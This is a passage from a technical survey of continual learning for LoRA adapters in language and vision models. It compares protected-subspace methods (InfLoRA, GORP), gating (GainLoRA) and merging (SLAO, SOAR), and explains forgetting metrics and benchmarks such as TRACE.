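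They also measured ΔWh, the change in a layer's output for an old input h. As ε rose, the spread of ΔWh narrowed and the network forgot less. For InfLoRA, Liang and Li found that accuracy rose as they increased ε, then fell because a larger protected subspace leaves less room for new tasks.

InfLoRA stores its subspace with a method called DualGPM, which comes from Liang and Li (2023), in *Adaptive Plasticity Improvement for Continual Learning*. While M spans at most half of the input space, DualGPM stores M. Once M grows past half, DualGPM stores an orthonormal basis M⊥ of everything orthogonal to it. If old tasks have used 3000 of a layer's 4096 dimensions, for instance, it stores the other 1096. Step 2 then becomes

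Ĥ = M⊥M⊥ᵀH,

which gives the same result as subtracting the protected part. Each later task removes directions from M⊥ where it previously added them to M. The number of stored vectors can never exceed half the input dimension, however many tasks arrive, whereas O-LoRA has to keep another reading matrix for every task.

(The rule for shrinking M⊥ seems to contain a slip. As printed, it limits the size of the part to be removed to 1 − ε of the total. Taken literally, it would remove nothing if the new task had one very large direction outside M. The limit makes sense if it applies to the part that stays unprotected.)

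Liang and Li also raise ε as training proceeds, according to

ε_t = ε + (1 − ε)t/T,

where T is the total number of tasks. With ten tasks and a starting value of 0.98, the threshold is 0.982 after the first task and 1 after the last. Someone who fine-tunes a model as requests come in does not know T and would need a different schedule.

### When the protection is exact

The protection is exact if every old input to every adapted layer lies in the stored subspace. In practice ε is below 1. At ε = 0.98, up to 2% of the squared size of the sampled inputs lies outside M, which corresponds to about 14% of their typical length (√0.02 ≈ 0.14). The new adapter reads only r of the unprotected directions, so it usually picks up less than that from old inputs. But InfLoRA chooses the directions where new inputs are largest, and old inputs may be large there too. M also depends on which examples the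 trainer samples. Saha and colleagues used only 100 to 300 per task, and an unusual old input may point in a direction missing from the sample. Finally, drift in the lower layers may turn old inputs into vectors outside M. Wang, Su and Ma similarly limit their claims about their own input-side projections for language models to the old-input directions they selected.

### The original image experiments

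Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on ViT-B/16, an image transformer pretrained on the ImageNet-21K photo collection. Each task introduced new classes, and at test time the model classified images among all the classes so far without being given the task each image came from. The main dataset was ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of 200 kinds of object.

With the classes split into 10 tasks, InfLoRA's final accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 64.3% for a single LoRA adapter trained throughout and 81.1% for joint training on all classes. The best competitor, HiDe-Prompt, which trains a separate set of prompt vectors for each task, reached 75.1%. With 20 tasks, InfLoRA reached 71.0%, the single adapter 57.0%, and the best competitor, another prompt method called CODA-Prompt, 67.3%. On DomainNet, InfLoRA beat CODA-Prompt by 74.5% to 73.2%, and on CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal, at 86.5%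 and 86.6%. O-LoRA was not among the baselines, so these experiments do not show whether InfLoRA or O-LoRA is better.

The ablation is more useful than the comparison for understanding the method. Liang and Li changed only how they chose the frozen reading matrix. The table gives final accuracy on ImageNet-R in percent.

| Rows of A | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.2 |
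| Leading directions of new inputs, old subspace not removed | 67.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Random directions orthogonal to the old subspace | 75.9 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| InfLoRA | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |

Removing the old subspace accounts for most of the gain. With 20 tasks, it raised accuracy by 12.6 points even when the directions were otherwise random, and choosing directions to suit the new task added only 2.2 more. Without the removal, choosing directions to suit the new task gave much lower accuracy than choosing them at random. This is probably because all the tasks contain similar images, so the directions in which new inputs are largest are also those in which old inputs are largest. An adapter that uses these directions disturbs the old tasks as much as possible.

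The variant with random directions orthogonal to the old subspace also learned the last task least well of the four, as expected if such directions are often not useful for the new task. The 2.2-point difference therefore probably comes from better plasticity.

Some of the remaining loss arose outside the adapters. These models had a classifier above the adapters, and orthogonal adapters do not protect it. In one experiment, Liang and Li stored the mean and covariance of each class's final features, sampled artificial features from these statistics and retrained the classifier on them. Accuracy on the 10-task sequence rose from 75.7% to 79.8%, which closed about three quarters of the gap to joint training. They also changed the optimizer, so the retrained classifier may not account for the whole gain.

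### Moving the method to language models

The algebra holds for any linear layer, so InfLoRA needed few changes for text. Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran it on T5 and Llama-2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They adapted the query and value matrices of the attention layers instead of the key and value matrices, to match earlier work on language models. They reduced the rank from 10 to 4 or 8, depending on the benchmark.

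The loss also had to change for language models. For images, Liang and Li computed it over only the current task's classes, so that training on new classes would not lower the scores of old ones. A language model uses the same vocabulary for every task, whether it is writing "positive" or a summary, so they used the ordinary next-token loss. There was also no growing classifier to contribute to forgetting. InfLoRA scored higher than O-LoRA on most of their task sequences, and adding a learned gate to each adapter improved both methods.

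The protected subspace may also be more restrictive for text. The layer receives a vector for every token, and instruction-tuning examples share many tokens, including common words and the fixed phrases of the prompt template. After the first task, the leading directions of these shared tokens are probably in M, so later adapters can no longer respond to them. This protects the old tasks, but if a new task requires the model to treat a familiar phrase differently, its adapter must use another direction that signals the change.

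### What it costs

InfLoRA trains only B, so for square weight matrices it has half as many trainable parameters as O-LoRA at the same rank. At rank 4, Liang and Li counted 0.59 million for InfLoRA and 1.18 million for O-LoRA on T5-Large, and 1.05 million and 2.10 million on Llama-2-7B. The saving is smaller on T5-XL, where A is smaller than B because the adapted matrices have 1024 inputs and 4096 outputs. InfLoRA trains 2.36 million parameters on that model and O-LoRA trains 2.95 million.

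In exchange, InfLoRA has to collect inputs and decompose them. It needs one forward pass over the data to choose A, and another after training to update M. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an epoch of training takes as much as three forward passes. Liang and Li trained for 50 or 100 epochs per task, which makes two extra passes negligible. For a single epoch, as in the original O-LoRA experiments with T5-large, two passes over all the data would add about two thirds to the computation. Using a sample of a few hundred examples would add much less but give a rougher estimate of the subspace.

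The decompositions take little compute. Liang and Li cite an upper bound of 10d³ operations for a d × d matrix, or about 690 billion for an input dimension of 4096. The query and value matrices of a block in Llama-2-7B read the same input, so its 32 blocks need 32 decompositions, or about 22 trillion operations. Running the model on 13 texts of 128 tokens each takes as much computation. *Brainstacks* (2026), a related method for language models, reduces the computation further with a randomized decomposition that approximates only the leading directions. Unlike InfLoRA, it decomposes the activations of frozen adapters on validation data from earlier domains, so the trainer must still have some of that data.

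A careless implementation of InfLoRA can use too much memory. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tried to include InfLoRA in a comparison on CIFAR-100 with a ViT-Base model but ran out of memory, and attributes this to the projection, particularly the gradient matrices that accumulate over several tasks. This is weak evidence against the method itself, because Liang and Li ran it on the same kind of model and dataset, and InfLoRA does not need to store gradient matrices.

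In language models, the collected inputs are more likely to take up too much memory. With 1000 examples of 500 tokens each, H has 500,000 columns. At a width of 4096 and two bytes per number, that is about 4 gigabytes for one layer and 131 gigabytes for 32 layers. The trainer can avoid storing H by building up the matrix HHᵀ one batch at a time. HHᵀ has the same leading input directions but only 4096 × 4096 entries, regardless of the number of tokens. Liang and Li decompose this smaller matrix when they build the subspaces for their gates.

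### Building the protected subspace from something else

InfLoRA depends on a record of past inputs, while later methods have used other information. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) stores nothing about earlier tasks and estimates the free directions from the model's current weights. *KeepLoRA* (2026), another method for vision-language models, keeps a record of earlier tasks and also protects the leading directions of the pretrained weights. It then chooses the new adapter's starting directions from the new task's gradient, whereas InfLoRA uses the task's inputs.

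For language models, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proposed GORP, which builds its subspace from gradients. They argue that a small sample of inputs may represent a language model's data poorly. Adam already keeps a running average of the gradients, called the first moment, so GORP uses that. After each task, it decomposes the first moment of every trained matrix and adds the leading directions to a stored basis S, using the same kind of energy threshold as Gradient Projection Memory. During later tasks, each gradient G becomes

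G − SSᵀG.

To stop S from growing without limit, GORP fixes its size and discards directions with small singular values.

GORP also trains more of the model than O-LoRA or InfLoRA. It updates full-size weight matrices alongside the adapters, compressing their gradients to a few directions to save memory. A new task can therefore change the model more freely than it could with only a rank-8 adapter.

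On T5-Large, averaged over three task orders for each benchmark, GORP scored 79.8 on the four-task benchmark and 76.0 on the 15-task one. O-LoRA scored 75.8 and 69.6, and joint training scored 80.0 and 76.5. GORP's performance on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 0.8 points on the four-task benchmark and 4.3 on the 15-task one, compared with 7.8 and 16.4 for O-LoRA. GORP's advantage over O-LoRA was smaller on LLaMA2-7B, where it scored 78.6 against 76.1 on the four-task benchmark. Training on T5-Large took about 128 seconds per task with either method. Wang, Lyu and colleagues did not compare GORP with InfLoRA.

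Their ablation suggests that projecting the adapters' gradients was not the main cause of the improvement. That step alone raised the four-task average only 0.7 points above O-LoRA's. Training the full-size matrices with projected gradients, without projecting the adapters' gradients, raised it by 2.0 points, and the complete method raised it by 3.9.

The stored directions also may not describe a whole task. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.9, a gradient from 20 steps ago counts only 12% as much as the latest one. The first moment at the end of training therefore reflects the last few dozen batches, whose loss gradients are the kind Farajtabar and colleagues avoided because they considered them uninformative.

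Another problem is that GORP projects the gradient before passing it to Adam, which divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's size. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1), which is orthogonal to it. On its first step, Adam would turn this gradient into roughly (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 2) is −1, so the update would again have a component in the protected subspace. Saha and colleagues did not have this problem because they used plain gradient descent. InfLoRA can use Adam safely because its constraint is in the frozen matrix A, which Adam does not update.

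## Combining the adapters when the task is not named

O-LoRA and InfLoRA produce one adapter per task, but later requests aren't labeled with the adapter they need. Both methods therefore add all the adapters to the model's weights. Newer methods scale each adapter according to the input or keep one adapter for all tasks.

### Task boundaries and task identity

A task boundary is the point in training where one task's data end and the next task's begin. Task identity is the label for the task an input belongs to. O-LoRA and InfLoRA need task boundaries during training but do not need an input's task identity at inference. Wang and colleagues list the need for task labels in training as a limitation of O-LoRA.

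The 2023 O-LoRA experiments with T5-large give a rough idea of how much it helps to know which task an input belongs to. One baseline was Progressive Prompts, which Razdaibiedina and colleagues introduced the same year. It learns a soft prompt for each task, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input, and joins it to the prompts of earlier tasks. When the model is used, someone has to name the task so that the model can use the right prompt. On the 15-task benchmark, Progressive Prompts averaged 77.9 and O-LoRA 69.6. Task order barely affected Progressive Prompts, whose averages ranged from 77.7 to 78.0, while O-LoRA's ranged from 64.8 to 72.3.

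The gap of 8.3 points combines the effect of knowing the task with the difference between training prompts and training adapters. Two other baselines help separate these effects. Fifteen separate models, which also need to be told the task, averaged 78.1, and a single model trained on all the data at once, without task labels, averaged 76.5. A model can therefore do nearly as well without the label if it learns the tasks together. Knowing the task helps here mainly because it lets a method keep apart tasks that it had to learn in sequence. On the four-task benchmark, where there are fewer tasks to keep apart, Progressive Prompts scored 75.1 and O-LoRA 75.8.

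Relying on task identity also makes new tasks harder to handle. Wang and colleagues point out that Progressive Prompts is tied to the tasks it trained on, so it has no matching learned prompt for a new kind of request. In instruction tuning, the task label is often redundant because the instruction describes the task and may list the permitted answers. A small network could work out from this text which adapters to use.

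### Adding, gating and merging

Summing the adapters gives the layer the weights W + Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ. Running the merged model takes no extra compute, but every adapter acts on every input. After 15 tasks, an input from task 1 also passes through the 14 adapters added later.

Gating multiplies each adapter by a number that depends on the input, so an adapter can be active for some requests and have almost no effect on others. This requires the trainer to keep all the adapters separate. Continual merging instead merges each newly trained adapter into a single shared one, then discards the new one. Storage stays constant, but the tasks have to share the same r directions per layer.

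### How GainLoRA keeps a new adapter away from old inputs

GainLoRA, the gated method that Liang and Li proposed in 2025, replaces the plain sum with

W + Σᵢ aᵢ(x)BᵢAᵢ,

where x is the whole input text and aᵢ(x) lies between 0 and 1. Each task has its own gate, a small network that computes aᵢ(x) once per input. The same number then scales that task's adapter in every layer of the model.

The gate starts from p₀, the average of the embeddings of the input's tokens, and computes

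p₁ = σ(G₁p₀), p₂ = σ(G₂p₁), a(x) = f(g · p₂).

The matrices G₁ and G₂ and the vector g are trainable, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. For Llama-2-7B, G₁ reduces 4096 numbers to 50 and G₂ expands them back to 4096. Each gate therefore has 0.41 million parameters, compared with 2.10 million for a rank-4 O-LoRA adapter. Because p₀ is an average, the gate's output depends on which words an input contains but not on their order. The fixed wording of an instruction may often be enough to recognize a task.

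The new gate is meant to output zero on every input from an earlier task, so that the new adapter adds nothing to any layer for those inputs, whatever A and B contain. One could train the gate to do this with examples from earlier tasks, but Liang and Li assume none are available and use two constraints instead.

The gate must start at zero on old inputs. Before training, the trainer removes from g the part that lies in the span of the old tasks' p₂ vectors, so that g · p₂ = 0 for all of them. The function f is

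f(b) = |2 sigmoid(b) − 1|,

which is 0 at b = 0, about 0.76 at b = 2 or b = −2, and approaches 1 further out. An ordinary sigmoid would output 0.5 at b = 0, which would leave the new adapter running at half strength on every old input.

The gate must also stay at zero for old inputs. Training on the new task pushes the gate open for new inputs, and it can open for old ones too because the loss does not include them. The trainer therefore projects every update to G₁, G₂ and g to be orthogonal to the inputs that layer of the gate receives on old tasks. For an old input, the vector p₀ comes from frozen embeddings, so it does not change. An update ΔG₁ with ΔG₁p₀ = 0 then leaves p₁ unchanged, the same argument holds for p₂, and an update to g that is orthogonal to p₂ leaves a(x) at zero.

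The trainer needs the p₁ and p₂ vectors that the old tasks produce in the new gate, but it no longer has those tasks' data. Each new gate therefore starts with a copy of the previous gate's G₁ and G₂. Projected updates don't change the vectors that old inputs produce, so the directions the trainer recorded after each earlier task remain valid. The trainer stores these directions in a Gradient Projection Memory, which for Llama-2-7B can never exceed 0.5% of the model's size.

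As with InfLoRA, the protection is exact only if the stored directions cover every old input. But the gate has only three layers, so approximation errors have fewer layers in which to accumulate than in a 32-layer transformer.

### What the gates achieve

Liang and Li tested GainLoRA on 15 tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The tasks cover dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarization and sentiment. They scored the sentiment tasks by accuracy and the rest by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. The table gives average performance (AP) and forgetting (FT) for Llama-2-7B on the first of their two task orders.

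| Version | O-LoRA adapters: AP | O-LoRA adapters: FT | InfLoRA adapters: AP | InfLoRA adapters: FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 39.37 | 15.84 | 42.93 | 11.23 |
| GainLoRA | 51.10 | 4.96 | 51.27 | 2.84 |
| Without the zero start | 44.02 | 11.71 | 50.48 | 3.48 |
| Without projected updates | 33.74 | 23.06 | 48.52 | 5.68 |
| Without either | 34.48 | 23.46 | 49.10 | 6.07 |

With O-LoRA adapters, the constraints make the gate useful. Forgetting was higher with an unconstrained gate than with no gate. Part of that difference may come from the training settings, because Liang and Li trained their own method for 50 epochs per task and took the baselines' settings from the official implementations. The last four rows are a safer comparison, and in them the two constraints together cut forgetting from 23.46 to 4.96.

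Removing the projected updates does more damage than removing the zero start. This makes sense because a gate that starts at zero but is updated without projection will soon open for old inputs too. A gate with projected updates but no zero start keeps its initial value for each old input, which limits the harm. InfLoRA adapters depend less on either constraint, presumably because their reading matrices already exclude most of the old inputs.

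Results were similar for the second task order and for Llama-2-13B. On the first order, gating reduced Llama-2-13B's forgetting from 14.15 to 4.78 with O-LoRA adapters and from 14.85 to 2.87 with InfLoRA adapters. Gating helped less on the 15-task classification benchmark. With the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL, it raised InfLoRA's average by about 1 point on that benchmark and by more than 4 points on SuperNI.

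With gates, the choice of adapter hardly affected the average score. Liang and Li also gated ordinary LoRA adapters, which had no orthogonality constraint. With T5-Large, these averaged 47.8 on the first SuperNI order, the same as gated O-LoRA, although forgetting was somewhat higher (3.7 points against 2.3). On the second order they were 1.4 points behind. So most of the protection came from orthogonality inside the gates, and making the adapters themselves orthogonal added a little.

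### A soft form of task identity

After GainLoRA trained T5-Large on the last of 15 tasks, the newest gate's outputs clustered near 0 for inputs from old tasks and near 1 for inputs from the new one. In effect, the gate had learned to recognize the new task. GainLoRA therefore doesn't need a task label at the time of use. It infers the task from the input, and a gate's output can also fall between 0 and 1 when the input only partly matches its task.

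A new adapter stays off for old inputs, but no constraint keeps an old adapter off for later ones. If an old adapter's gate opens for a new task's inputs, the new adapter trains on top of the old one's contribution and can build on it. The method does not determine what the gates will do for a request unlike any of the training tasks. But Liang and Li found that gating reduced the loss of general ability on six standard tests, which suggests that the gates don't do much harm on such requests.

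The gate's ability to recognize old inputs still limits the result. In a variant with replay, Liang and Li dropped the constraints and trained each new gate directly to close on synthetic examples of old tasks. On the first SuperNI order with Llama-2-7B, this raised the InfLoRA version's average score from 51.3 to 55.9 and reduced forgetting from 2.84 to 0.95.

Gated adapters can no longer be merged into the weight matrix, because aᵢ(x) changes with each input. For an input of 128 tokens, Llama-2-7B with 15 gated adapters needs 1709 billion operations, compared with 1701 billion for the merged model, an increase of 0.47%. On the smaller T5-Large the increase is 2.3%. Nearly all of the extra computation comes from the adapters. In Llama-2-7B, each rank-4 adapter has 2.1 million weights, and at two operations per weight and token, 15 of them need about 8.05 billion operations for 128 tokens.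 The gates run once per input and need about 0.01 billion. The extra computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks and to the rank. At 150 tasks, the increase for Llama-2-7B would be nearly 5%.

### Merging everything into one adapter

Qiao and Mahdavi (2026), in *Merge before Forget*, give up separate adapters altogether. Their method, SLAO, keeps one merged adapter for use and one recently trained adapter as a starting point for the next task. When task i arrives, the trainer does the following:

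1. Take the reading matrix from the end of task i − 1 and replace its rows with orthonormal rows that span the same space. Keep the writing matrix from the end of task i − 1 unchanged.
2. Train both matrices on the new task with the ordinary loss, which gives Aᵢ and Bᵢ.
3. Use Aᵢ as the merged reading matrix, and update the merged writing matrix by

B_merged ← B_merged + (1/√i)(Bᵢ − B_merged).

SLAO uses "orthogonal" in a different sense from O-LoRA. The rows of its new reading matrix are orthogonal to one another, but they span the same space as the previous task's reading matrix. SLAO doesn't separate tasks by direction, although Qiao and Mahdavi describe the new task as starting in an orthogonal subspace.

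The merging rule might seem to let old tasks fade away, since each step pulls the merged matrix towards the newest one. But each Bᵢ starts from the previous one and so still contains the earlier changes, except where later training has undone them. Write Δᵢ for the change that task i made to the writing matrix. After four tasks, the rule gives

B_merged = B₁ + 0.94Δ₂ + 0.79Δ₃ + 0.5Δ₄.

The rule introduces each new change gradually, giving the newest change the smallest weight and raising that weight towards 1 as further tasks arrive.

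Qiao and Mahdavi merge only the writing matrices because they found that, across 15 separately trained adapters, the reading matrices were much more alike than the writing matrices. If all the adapters started from the same random values, the reading matrices could be alike simply because the reading matrix, A, changes little in training. By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues found that reading subspaces overlapped hardly more than random ones. SLAO doesn't depend on whether separately trained reading matrices are alike, because it passes A on from task to task, which keeps successive reading matrices close.

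With Llama-2-7B-chat, SLAO had the best average on all three benchmarks among the methods that used no old data, real or synthetic:

| Method | Four tasks | 15 tasks | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained throughout | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| InfLoRA | 79.6 | 69.8 | 19.3 |
| SLAO | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| Joint training | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

SLAO's lead over O-LoRA is small on the classification tasks and large on SuperNI. In the 2025 version of *Merge before Forget*, Qiao and Mahdavi report that scores on earlier tasks fell over the 15-task sequences by an average of 3.5 points for SLAO and 4.0 for O-LoRA, so SLAO forgets about as much as O-LoRA on those tasks. SLAO also trains faster, taking 1 hour 59 minutes for the 15 tasks on one A100 GPU, compared with 2 hours 47 minutes for O-LoRA and almost 5 hours for InfLoRA.

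Most of SLAO's success comes from where each new adapter starts. When every adapter started with a random A and a B of zeros, the four-task average fell from 80.4 to 65.7 and the 15-task average from 74.8 to 59.6. Qiao and Mahdavi also used the better starting point with KnOTS, an existing method for merging adapters. Its four-task average rose from 68.2 to 80.1 and its 15-task average from 59.9 to 73.8, close to SLAO's. The orthonormal restart in step 1 added half a point or less on the two classification benchmarks and 3.4 points on SuperNI.

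These figures don't show whether merging beats gating, because GainLoRA was not among the baselines. Comparing scores across the two papers would be misleading, because on the same SuperNI order InfLoRA scored 42.9 in the GainLoRA experiments and 16.5 in the SLAO experiments. That gap is much larger than the one either paper reports between its own method and InfLoRA. Qiao and Mahdavi used the chat version of the model and trained for only five epochs per task.

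### Matching the columns before merging

Merging two writing matrices entry by entry makes sense only if their columns belong to the same reading directions. Suppose A₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A₂ has the same rows in the opposite order. With a single output, B₁ = (2, 0) and B₂ = (0, 2) give the same update, B₁A₁ = B₂A₂ = (2, 0). But the average of B₁ and B₂ is (1, 1), and multiplying it by A₂ gives (1, 1) instead of the original update.

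*Making LoRA Identifiable*, which came out after SLAO, addresses this with a method called SOAR. Because SOAR keeps the rows of A orthonormal, two pairs of B and A that give the same update can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Before merging, SOAR rotates the old B to fit the new B as closely as possible, which takes one small singular value decomposition. It then merges B column by column. A column keeps much of its old value if the old and new versions point the same way and are close in size. Otherwise it takes its new value.

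The rotation depends only on the two writing matrices, so it can make different updates look the same. Suppose the reading matrix has not changed, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both tasks, and that B₁ = (2, 0) and B₂ = (0, 2) as before. The updates are now different, but SOAR would still rotate B₁ onto B₂, find perfect agreement and keep only the new task's update. Real writing matrices have thousands of rows, so a rotation of 32 columns can't hide a difference so completely. Still, comparing the reading matrices would be a more direct way to find the right rotation.

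With Qwen3-8B, SOAR did better than SLAO on all three benchmarks, averaging 89.5 against 86.0 on four tasks, 71.0 against 68.5 on a longer sequence, and 51.6 against 47.8 on SuperNI. Adding SOAR's merging step to SLAO's orthonormal restart gained 1.5 points on SuperNI. Keeping A orthonormal throughout but merging as SLAO does gained 0.6, and using both of SOAR's changes gained 3.8.

In the same experiments, gating did far worse than merging. GainLoRA averaged 36.9 on SuperNI, only 2.1 points above O-LoRA's 34.8, whereas Liang and Li had found gains of 12 to 14 points with Llama-2-7B. The difference might come from a newer model, shorter training or a poorly tuned baseline. *Making LoRA Identifiable* also wrongly describes InfLoRA as a routing method, so its results for rival methods deserve some caution. It is unclear whether gating or merging works better on current models.

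*Orthogonal Mixture-of-Expert Low-Rank Adapter for Continual Learning* (ICML 2026) combines gating with orthogonality inside the adapter. It builds the router into the reading matrix and imposes orthogonality only on the writing matrix, to preserve plasticity. Orthogonal writing matrices don't keep a new adapter from changing old outputs, so any protection against this would have to come from the router. The method matched the accuracy of the best existing method on the MTIL benchmark while training fewer parameters. MTIL tests models that classify images with the help of text, so this result is only indirect evidence about language models.

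### Blurred boundaries and returning tasks

GainLoRA, SLAO and SOAR do not need the task's identity at inference, but all three still need task boundaries during training. Their experiments present each dataset once, with a clean break before the next. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer requests is more likely to see the mix of topics shift gradually and old topics return.

If the trainer misses a boundary between tasks, both tasks are trained into one adapter. All these methods act only when a new adapter begins, so they don't protect the earlier task from the later one. During that stretch of training, the model forgets as it would with ordinary LoRA.

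An unnecessary boundary causes the opposite problem. Suppose the trainer splits one task in two and treats the second half as new. InfLoRA then removes the directions that the first half's inputs occupy, which are the ones the second half needs. A threshold of 0.98 leaves the new adapter about 2% of the inputs' squared size. O-LoRA's penalty pushes the new adapter away from the input directions the first one learned to use. In GainLoRA, the new gate stays close to zero because the inputs resemble earlier ones, so the new adapter receives almost no gradient.

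A returning task has the same effect, which is harmless if the old adapter still gives the right answers. In the 15-task sequences, for example, Amazon reviews come directly after Yelp reviews, and what counts as a positive review is the same in both. The effect is a problem when the answers have changed. If a shop revises its refund policy and fine-tunes the model on the same questions with new answers, the model could learn the new policy only to the extent that the protection of the old inputs was imperfect. SLAO does not have this barrier, but it would incorporate the correction slowly. If this were the sixteenth task, the merged adapter would take on a quarter of the change at first.

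A trainer who recognizes a returning task could resume training its original adapter instead of adding a new one. This requires knowing which task the training data belongs to, as well as when the task changes, and it alters an adapter that later ones may depend on.

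## Measuring forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Researchers usually summarize a continual learning run with two numbers. Average performance (AP) is the mean score over all tasks after training on the last one, and forgetting (FT) is the average drop from each earlier task's best score to its final score. To compute both, researchers test the model on every task so far after training on each one, and record the scores as a new row in a table.

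### AP and FT, worked through

With three tasks, the table might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 80 | | |
| After task 2 | 74 | 70 | |
| After task 3 | 71 | 66 | 75 |

Write S(j, i) for the score on task i after training on task j, and T for the number of tasks. Liang and Li define the two measures as

AP = (1/T) Σᵢ S(T, i), with i running from 1 to T, and

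FT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [maxₗ S(l, i) − S(T, i)], with i and l running from 1 to T − 1.

In the example, AP is (71 + 66 + 75)/3 = 70.7. The score on task 1 fell from 80 to 71 and the score on task 2 fell from 70 to 66, so FT is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. FT excludes the last task because no later training could have damaged it.

A method can also have low forgetting because it never learned much. Suppose another method barely changes the model:

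| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 62 | | |
| After task 2 | 62 | 50 | |
| After task 3 | 61 | 50 | 52 |

Its FT is only 0.5 points, but its AP is 54.3, and by the end it performs worse on every task than the method with an FT of 6.5 points.

AP and FT together reveal how well a method learned the tasks in the first place. If the last task's only score counts as its best, the average of the best scores is

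AP + FT × (T − 1)/T.

This gives 75.0 for the first table and 54.7 for the second.

The formula helps to explain Liang and Li's T5-Large results. On one order of 15 classification tasks, O-LoRA forgot 3.7 points and InfLoRA 4.2, a difference about as large as O-LoRA's variation between random seeds. InfLoRA still had a higher AP, 75.2 against 71.0, because it learned the tasks better, with best scores averaging 79.1 against O-LoRA's 74.4. On SuperNI, the best scores were closer, at 44.2 for O-LoRA and 46.9 for InfLoRA, but O-LoRA forgot 19.2 points and InfLoRA 7.6. A single LoRA adapter trained throughout learned the SuperNI tasks best, with best scores averaging 51.7, but then forgot almost everything and finished with an AP of 7.3.

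Many papers report backward transfer instead of FT. It compares a task's final score with its score immediately after training on that task, and it is negative when the model forgets. The two measures differ when a score rises before it falls. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that stores 200 old examples per task and limits how far the model's internal features drift on them. The paper includes the method's full score table for TRACE's eight tasks. On a task about central bank statements, accuracy was 69.8 after training, rose to 72.4 four tasks later and ended at 70.6. This is a gain of 0.8 under backward transfer and a loss of 1.8 under FT. Over the whole table, backward transfer is about −0.5 and FT is 0.9.

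Definitions of backward transfer also vary. Zhang and colleagues divide the sum by T − 1, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide it by T in *TRACE*. With eight tasks, the TRACE formula gives a value one-eighth smaller for the same drops.

### What the benchmarks demand

The most common benchmark consists of text-classification datasets. The model identifies the topic of a news item, a question or an encyclopedia entry in AG News, Yahoo Answers and DBpedia, and the sentiment of a review in Amazon and Yelp. Wang and colleagues name all five datasets in the O-LoRA paper, but the three task orders in its appendix leave out Yelp. O-LoRA's score on what some later papers call the five-task benchmark is therefore an average over four tasks. Each prompt lists the permitted answers, so the model only has to choose one.

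The 15-task sequence contains all five datasets and ten more. In MNLI, RTE and CB, the model must decide how two sentences are logically related; in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing; and in WiC, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. COPA, BoolQ and MultiRC test question answering, while SST-2 and IMDB test sentiment classification of movie reviews. Each task has only 1000 training examples. The main difficulty is the length of the sequence, since the answers are still short labels. Some tasks are also so similar that training on one may restore performance on another.

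The 15 SuperNI tasks require different kinds of output. They include writing the next line of a conversation, summarizing a Reddit post, extracting the relation between two words and naming the emotion in a text. The model has to retain the form of each task's answers as well as the ability to find them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built TRACE because they considered the older classification benchmarks too easy for chat models. Developers had also used some of the same datasets for instruction tuning, so a model might already know a task before the sequence starts. TRACE has eight tasks in a fixed order, with 5000 training and 2000 test examples each:

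1. C-STANCE: judge the stance of a Chinese social media post towards a target that did not appear in training.
2. FOMC: classify statements by US central bankers as hawkish, dovish or neutral.
3. MeetingBank: summarize a city council meeting.
4. Py150: write the next line of a Python program.
5. ScienceQA: answer multiple-choice questions from school science.
6. NumGLUE-cm: solve arithmetic problems that need some common sense.
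7. NumGLUE-ds: solve arithmetic problems with a quantitative or scientific setting.
8. 20Minuten: simplify a German news article.

The training answers for the two arithmetic tasks contain only the final number, while those for ScienceQA also include the reasoning. TRACE has separate tests of general ability, instruction following and safety.

AP on SuperNI and TRACE combines accuracy with measures of text overlap, so an AP of 50 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. In the SAE-FD run, ScienceQA scored 82.4 immediately after training and German simplification scored 22.5, but a one-point loss on either task lowers AP by the same amount.

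### Why researchers vary the order

Tasks near the end of the sequence have less time to be forgotten, and the last task strongly influences how the model answers the others. In *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on the 15 tasks in three orders, with final averages of 56.7, 52.7 and 15.9. The first two orders end with Yahoo Answers, and the third ends with MultiRC, BoolQ and WiC, which all ask for a judgement such as true or false. After the third order, the model may have kept giving such answers when asked for a topic or a sentiment.

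Three orders are a small sample, since four tasks can be arranged in 24 ways and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. Reporting the score for each order is more useful than reporting only the average, because a company that fine-tunes a model as requests arrive gets one order and can't choose it. Zhang and colleagues list TRACE's single fixed order as a limitation of their results.

### The scores

The table lists results for O-LoRA and InfLoRA on these benchmarks. A dash means no figure is given here. In the TRACE rows from Wang, Zhang and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, the FT column gives the loss measured by backward transfer, written as a positive number.

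| Tasks | Model | Source | O-LoRA AP | O-LoRA FT | InfLoRA AP | InfLoRA FT | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classification | T5-Large | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 75.8 | – | – | – | 80.0 |
| Four classification | LLaMA-7B | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 76.1 | – | – | – | 77.1 |
| Four classification | T5-Large | Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026 | 75.3 | – | – | – | – |
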